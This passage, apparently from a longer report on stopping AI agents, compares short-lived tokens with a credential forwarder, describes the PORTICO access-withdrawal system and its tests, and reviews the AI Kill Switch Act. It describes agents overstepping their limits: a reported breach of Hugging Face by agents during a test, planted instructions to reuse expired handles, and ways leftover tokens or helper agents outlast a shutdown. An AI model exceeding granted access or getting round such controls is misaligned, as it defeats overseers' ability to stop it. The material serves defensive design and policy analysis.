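With the forwarder, the agent never has the token, so the accomplice cannot collect it. An accomplice who found a way to send requests to the forwarder would also lose access at 12:05.

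If a token lasts L minutes and the company stops the agent d minutes after issuing it, a copy of the token works for another L − d minutes. Here that is 60 − 5, or 55 minutes. If the company is equally likely to stop the agent at any point in the token's life, a copy works for another L/2 minutes on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for a five-minute one. Five-minute tokens therefore come close to matching the forwarder, but the company must issue 12 an hour instead of one.

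The forwarder runs until somebody decides to switch it off. If nobody notices the attack, the forwarder keeps working all afternoon, while an unrenewed token stops at 13:00. An expiry time on the forwarder would avoid this.

Neither mechanism repairs the five services. If a harmful change has deleted customer records, the company needs a backup to restore them. The company also can't recall data that the agent has already sent to someone. The fifth change may not have reached the production servers by 12:05, but the deployment program will still install it unless someone stops that program too. If the forwarder allowed the agent to create a new key, that key still works.

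### Access that outlives the step that needed it

Agents can also keep unnecessary access when nothing has gone wrong, because nobody withdraws it between steps. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for temporary access that an agent keeps after the reason for granting it has ended. PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools, is meant to prevent this.

PORTICO issues handles, which are references that each cover one resource and particular effects, such as reading or writing a certain file. Each handle belongs to one grant and stops working when that grant closes. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another:

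1. A written contract for the task gives the agent the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It lets the agent request the second file but forbids it to read some packaging notes.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues handles for reading and writing it.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through those handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the options that the model sees.
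5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The agent can't prolong or reopen a grant by giving a good reason. PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person. It ignores the model's statement that a step is complete.

To test closure separately, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of the task. When the agent later tried to reread a file from a closed grant, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the project's version-control data or contact an outside address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version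 carried them all out.

These results follow almost directly from the design, since the two versions differ only in whether they withdraw access. They confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse leftover access without such an instruction. Santos-Grueiro also warns against reading the live cases as estimates of how often attacks succeed.

The broader tests give better evidence of the drawbacks. One set put forbidden resources within the agent's reach, and another used ordinary coding tasks, many of which required extra access partway through.

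| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden effect (first set) | Tasks completed (second set) |
|---|---|---|
| full access | 100% | 97% |
| fixed list of allowed tools | 82% | 97% |
| PORTICO with only the starting access | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

Temporary grants recovered most of the work that the narrow starting access had blocked. PORTICO still completed fewer runs than the fixed list in the second set, 161 of 185 compared with 180. The zeros warrant some caution, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what counted as forbidden.

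Every arrangement completed all 14 tasks in real open-source Python projects without a forbidden effect, so the tasks didn't distinguish between the arrangements. In a supplementary comparison on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while a version that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't request access again.

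Like Progent, PORTICO controls only the tool calls that pass through it. A call approved before the grant closes may still take effect afterwards unless the system checks the handle again just before execution. Withdrawing a handle doesn't erase what the model has read. PORTICO also inherits any mistake in the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much work it takes to write a good one.

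The invented company could use the same idea for an agent that releases repairs. Each grant would allow one merge into one repository and close when the code host recorded the merge. The agent could then change at most one production service per grant, instead of having standing access to all 12. But if the contract allowed a grant for every repository, the agent could still change all of them over time, one grant after another.

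### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Congress has not passed it. In late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends.

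The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if a company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The company would have to be able to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

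The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, restricting one of its capabilities or moving an operation to a backup system. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites autonomous agents among the reasons for the bill. But the listed powers all concern the model and its users' access to it, and the text does not mention credentials, tokens or accounts at other companies.

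Stopping the model would still achieve a lot, because a leftover token does nothing until someone uses it. Shutting down a model also stops every agent that depends on it, including those nobody has found, which cancelling tokens one at a time can't do. But a shutdown wouldn't stop a scheduled job that runs without the model, a person with a copied password, or a helper agent that runs on another company's model.

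The department might be able to go somewhat further. Its orders "may include" the listed actions, so it could arguably also order an AI company to cancel credentials the company issued. A rule about restricting capabilities might also cover an agent's connections to outside tools. Both readings are uncertain, and under either one the orders would bind only the AI company. The customer's code host, or an email provider where an agent has opened an account, would have no duty to act.

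After an order, the company would have to preserve its records and notify the system's operators and users. Those records could help investigators find leftover accounts and tokens, and a customer who received the notice might cancel its agents' access. But the notice would only have to describe the order and how it might affect the recipient. The bill doesn't require the company to list agents' powers or to warn outsiders whose systems an agent has entered.

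The order power might not have applied to the breach that prompted the bill. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might still cover the breach.

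Suppose an order under the bill had stopped the hypothetical agent's model at 12:05. If the accomplice was another agent on the same model, the merges would have stopped after the fifth. If the accomplice was a person with the copied one-hour token, all 12 services would have changed by 12:12.
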